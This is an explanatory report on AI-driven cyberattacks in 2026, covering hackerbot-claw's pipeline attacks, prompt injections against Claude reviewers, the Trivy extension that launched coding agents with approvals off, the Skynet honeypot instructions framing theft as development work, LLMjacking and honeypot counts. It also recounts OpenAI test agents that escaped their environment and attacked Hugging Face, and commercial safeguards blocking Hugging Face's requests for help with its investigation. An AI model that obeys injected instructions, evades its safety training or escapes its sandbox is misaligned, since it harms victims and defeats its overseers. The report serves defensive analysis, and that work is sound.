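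All the successful attacks exploited one of two well-known mistakes. Some pipelines ran code from a stranger's pull request with the project's own permissions, and others inserted a name chosen by a stranger into a command. In InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects*, the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly compares the attacks to SQL injection. The remedy is also conventional. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* reports that the company's scanner had detected the flaw in Trivy's pipeline three months before the attack.

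The attacker submitted six pull requests to awesome-go over 18 hours, and only the last two worked. Sharma attributes the first four failures to a technical error. In *Hackerbot-Claw*, an analysis for the security company Pillar Security, Cohen (2026) instead interprets them as quick probes, all made within 30 minutes. The attacker returned that evening, got some code to run, and 11 minutes later submitted a version that also stole the token. The token would have expired after about an hour, and nobody has established whether the attacker used it.

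Datadog's experience shows how little time defenders had. Its AI reviewer raised an alarm 33 seconds after the first malicious pull request, but the pipeline had already started the attacker's command, which happened to fail. A second pull request arrived 18 minutes later, and this time the command worked within 15 seconds. The attacker could then add a harmless file change on a new branch, but company-wide rules protected the main code, and no secrets leaked. The limits on permissions did more than the alarm to contain the damage.

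### Four prompt injections against Claude

ambient-code used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review pull requests. The attacker replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to alter the README, commit the change and post a false approval. The pipeline loaded this file as trusted guidance, which is the weakness that Isbarov and colleagues tested. Claude recognised the injection, refused, and warned the maintainers not to merge the change. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried a subtler version that looked like project policy, and Claude refused again.

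The harness also kept Claude from editing files or committing changes, so two of the three instructions would have failed even if Claude had obeyed them. Claude could still read pull requests and post comments, so the limits probably wouldn't have stopped the false approval, which only required a comment.

As well as the AI reviewer, the attacker targeted a Claude-based agent that sorts new issues. Hamsen and colleagues found prompt injections for it in both of the issues on Datadog's main repository that Cohen treats as decoys. One had instructions to label every open issue, and the other had instructions to add the attacker to the list of people responsible for the code. The attacker had tailored the text to defences in the agent's prompt, but Claude ignored both injections.

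The four failed attempts are weak evidence that agents like these are safe, because each agent faced only two attempts and most of the texts openly asked for something unrelated to the agent's task. Hamsen and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds 21.7% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 40.7% against the older Sonnet 4.5. They also found more than 10,000 public workflows that use the same Claude component. There is also no sign that hackerbot-claw practiced on a copy of its targets, as GPT-Red did before attacking OpenAI's vending-machine agent.

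### The takeover of Trivy

Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, suffered the worst damage. Someone used a stolen token to make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a malicious version of Trivy's VS Code extension.

According to Cohen, the extension tried to start five coding agents on the developer's computer, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, with their approval steps switched off. It then gave them a prompt of about 2,000 words that presented the theft of passwords and other secrets as a compliance investigation. A later version contained instructions to post the results to a new repository under the developer's account. Cohen found no such public repositories, so there is no evidence that this version worked on anyone.

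An extension that can start programs on a computer can usually search it for passwords too, so the agents gave the attacker little new access. But they let the attacker search without writing a program to do it, and send data out through an account the developer already used.

It is less clear that an AI system stole the token. Sharma writes that hackerbot-claw took it on February 28 and used it 19 minutes later. But a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer compiled from GitHub's audit logs, reproduced by Robert, shows someone using the token at 12:01 UTC on February 27, 15 hours before the hackerbot-claw pull request that supposedly stole it. Another account, MegaGame10418, had attacked the same pipeline just after midnight on the 27th.

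BoostSecurity reports that the maintainer thinks the same attacker probably controlled both accounts. It calls MegaGame10418's method classic and not innovative, and no public evidence shows that a model carried out that first attack. The logs are better evidence than a reconstruction from public pages, so the most damaging part of a campaign labeled "AI" may have begun with a conventional theft.

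As with Cline, a cleanup mistake made the compromise worse. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* reports that the stolen token stayed valid for another 20 days. Trivy's security advisory, which GCVE reproduces, describes a second compromise in March as a continuation of the first.

### How autonomous hackerbot-claw was

Much of the evidence for autonomy is the account's speed. Cohen reports that the account made its first change 11 seconds after copying a repository, and that some of its probes ran in 59-second cycles. Nobody types that fast, but an ordinary script could work at that speed, especially if someone had prepared the changes in advance. The timings show that the activity was automated, but not that a language model made the decisions.

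Other details suggest that a person was involved. Ten times, mostly during the same hours of the day, someone manually started the software that updated the account's profile. About half an hour after the Trivy attack, someone made those public updates less frequent, which would attract less attention. In the summary, Cohen calls it highly likely that the agent operated autonomously, but in the detailed assessment, Cohen judges that a human operator chose the targets and strategy and used a model to carry out the attacks. Cohen considers the "autonomous agent" persona partly a cover story.

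BoostSecurity says the attacker used OpenClaw, which would make some autonomy plausible. The claim about Opus 4.5 comes from the attacker. Investigators would need records from the attacker or the company that served the model to establish which decisions the model made.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's finding, based on its own records, that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations in 2025, with AI doing 80–90% of the work. Even a developer's records can be incomplete, because attackers can divide their work among several companies' models.

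### The Skynet honeypot case

A honeypot is a decoy system that researchers expose to the internet to attract attackers. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec caught an offensive agent with a honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service. The agent's operators wanted to run it on someone else's model, so they sent the decoy their complete instructions. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes these instructions.

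The instructions directed the model to find vulnerable systems, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency for the operators. They came with about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. They also described stealing secrets as ordinary development work, to get past a commercial model's safety training. The operators called the unsupervised mode "Skynet", though some news reports use that name for the whole agent.

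The honeypot ran none of this, so the case shows what the operators wanted, but not whether a real model would have obeyed or could have kept going for close to 100,000 steps. Symantec recorded more than 127,000 outside requests to the honeypot, most of them from people or programs looking for exposed AI systems. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec doesn't say how many attackers were behind them or how many victims the agent had.

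The agent in this attack looks for models left open to the internet and for exposed MCP servers, which could give it another agent's tools. The attack doesn't depend on prompt injection, and a password would keep the agent out of many of these systems. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, Symantec's researchers say that none of the techniques are new, but that combining them in one agent lowers the skill an attacker needs.

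In addition to Symantec's case, honeypots run by Zenity Labs caught three operators between March and May who were using exposed models to run offensive tools. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) adds that one of the operators had aimed its tool at a working French auction site.

### Why stolen model access pays for more attacks

An agent may call a model hundreds of times during one attack, which costs money. Attackers can pass that cost to a victim by stealing access to a model, a practice often called LLMjacking. This also hides their identity and avoids the risk that an AI company will ban their account. Exposed private servers are especially attractive because, as Sysdig notes, they have no usage quotas or invoices.

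Skynet's tools included some for finding leaked keys and open AI services. Symantec therefore believes the operators designed Skynet to sustain itself, so that it could use access stolen in one break-in to carry out the next.

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled cases with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day. The worst reached $1 million. Even $100,000 could pay for hundreds of attack libraries like PIMiner's, or for the many queries needed to train an attacker model like RL-Hammer.

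SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* describes a campaign, uncovered by Pillar Security, in which criminals took over exposed models and MCP servers, sold access to them, stole data and tried to reach internal systems. Techzine reports that the campaign involved tens of thousands of attacks. Infobae reports that the associated market offered models from more than 30 providers at well below the normal price.

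Many AI systems are exposed to theft and attack. SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly accessible servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models, and about half could take actions as well as generate text. GreyNoise, which monitors hostile internet traffic, recorded 91,403 attack sessions against exposed AI systems between October 2025 and January 2026 and traced them to two large reconnaissance campaigns. Ordinary scanning software could have carried out all of these attacks without AI.

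### Cases with more and less human direction

Acronis investigated BOSSAI, an operation in which a human operator assigned work to more than ten AI models through the messaging apps WeChat and LINE. Help Net Security reports that the targets included emergency services and government systems in Taiwan and universities in Thailand. Some tools ran without approval, and reusable instructions carried knowledge from one campaign to the next, so one person could direct several operations at once.

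JADEPUFFER offers better evidence that a model made decisions during an attack. Express Computer's *Meet JADEPUFFER* describes how the attacker entered through Langflow, a framework for building AI applications, then broke into a separate production server, encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and demanded a ransom. When a login failed, the attacker tested two explanations and corrected its own code within 31 seconds, whereas a script can usually only retry the step or handle errors its author foresaw.

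Sysdig, which investigated the case, calls it the first ransomware operation run entirely by an AI agent. Sysdig's evidence mostly concerns what happened after the break-in, so a person could still have chosen the victim, given the agent its goal and arranged to collect the ransom.

Google found a record on an attacker's server of a system called exploit_agent, which compared web applications before and after security updates, identified the flaw each update had fixed, and wrote and launched an attack on it. Help Net Security reports that Google considers this the first time it has seen criminals automate both writing and launching an attack without a person involved. But a person still built the system, which was labeled a pilot in its settings.

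AI agents may attack a company without a criminal directing them. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an intrusion into its systems from start to finish. Radware's *Cyberthreats Reach the Automated Tipping Point* puts the intrusion at nearly 17,600 actions. Datadog Security Labs' *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* traces it to an OpenAI test of hacking ability, in which agents escaped their test environment and coordinated through a shared message board. Apparently no one had told the agents to attack a real company. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on commercial models kept blocking its requests for help, so it used the open model GLM 5.2 instead.

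### Counting AI attackers

These cases don't show how common AI attackers are. The best-known attempt to count them is *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025), from the research group Palisade. The researchers set up decoy servers with prompt injections in the text shown to visitors. An ordinary bot would ignore the injection, but a language model might follow it. A person might follow it too, but would usually take longer to respond than a model. In the researchers' tests, AI agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

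Over about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents, or about one per million attempts. The researchers describe one session that was slow enough that they suspected a person. A single bot can make thousands of attempts, so the share of attackers using AI could have been much higher than one in a million.

The honeypot only detects agents that fall for an injection. The best injection worked every time on the GPT-4o agents in the tests, but newer models resist simple injections much better, so the honeypot could miss them.

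No comparable public count seems to have replaced this one. Symantec's count of 127,000 requests and GreyNoise's count of 91,403 sessions are newer, but they measure interest in exposed AI systems and don't identify what kind of software made the requests. The three operators Zenity reported used AI, but there is no total to compare them with. Mittelsteadt and colleagues wrote in 2026 that policymakers lack the empirical evidence to assess the threat from offensive agents, and recommended that existing honeypot operators start collecting data on these agents.

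Published cases are also a biased sample. hackerbot-claw advertised itself, Skynet's operators sent their instructions to a decoy, and exploit_agent's server was open to the internet. An attacker who avoided such mistakes would be less likely to appear in a report. And security companies have a reason to describe an attack as the first of its kind.

### The UK's judgement in November 2026

On November 24, 2026, the UK's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the increase affected several sectors. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency blamed the combination of widely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or model access sold by illegal resellers. The agency said AI had made attacks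 faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses exploited were new.

The agency gave no count, but it hears from victims in many industries, so its view of the trend is better evidence than any single case. The cases are mostly consistent with that view. hackerbot-claw exploited old pipeline flaws, Skynet looked for services without passwords, and JADEPUFFER used a signing key that had been public since 2020. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* quotes the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, making the same point about vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for too long.

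According to Google, attackers exploited 22 previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. "Not novel" may understate this change. The figures don't show that AI found the flaws, which may be of familiar kinds. But a company can't install an update for a flaw that nobody has reported, so basic precautions help less against such attacks.

The judgement in the November statement is also compatible with the NCSC's earlier warning that prompt injection, a weakness in AI targets, may never have a complete fix. The statement concerned what AI attackers do, and so far they have mostly attacked targets other than AI systems. They have little need for prompt injection while unpatched software and open servers are so easy to find.

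Google says attackers' current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that help defenders catch them. It expects the frameworks to become stealthier as the models improve. If they do, public case reports would capture a smaller share of the attacks.
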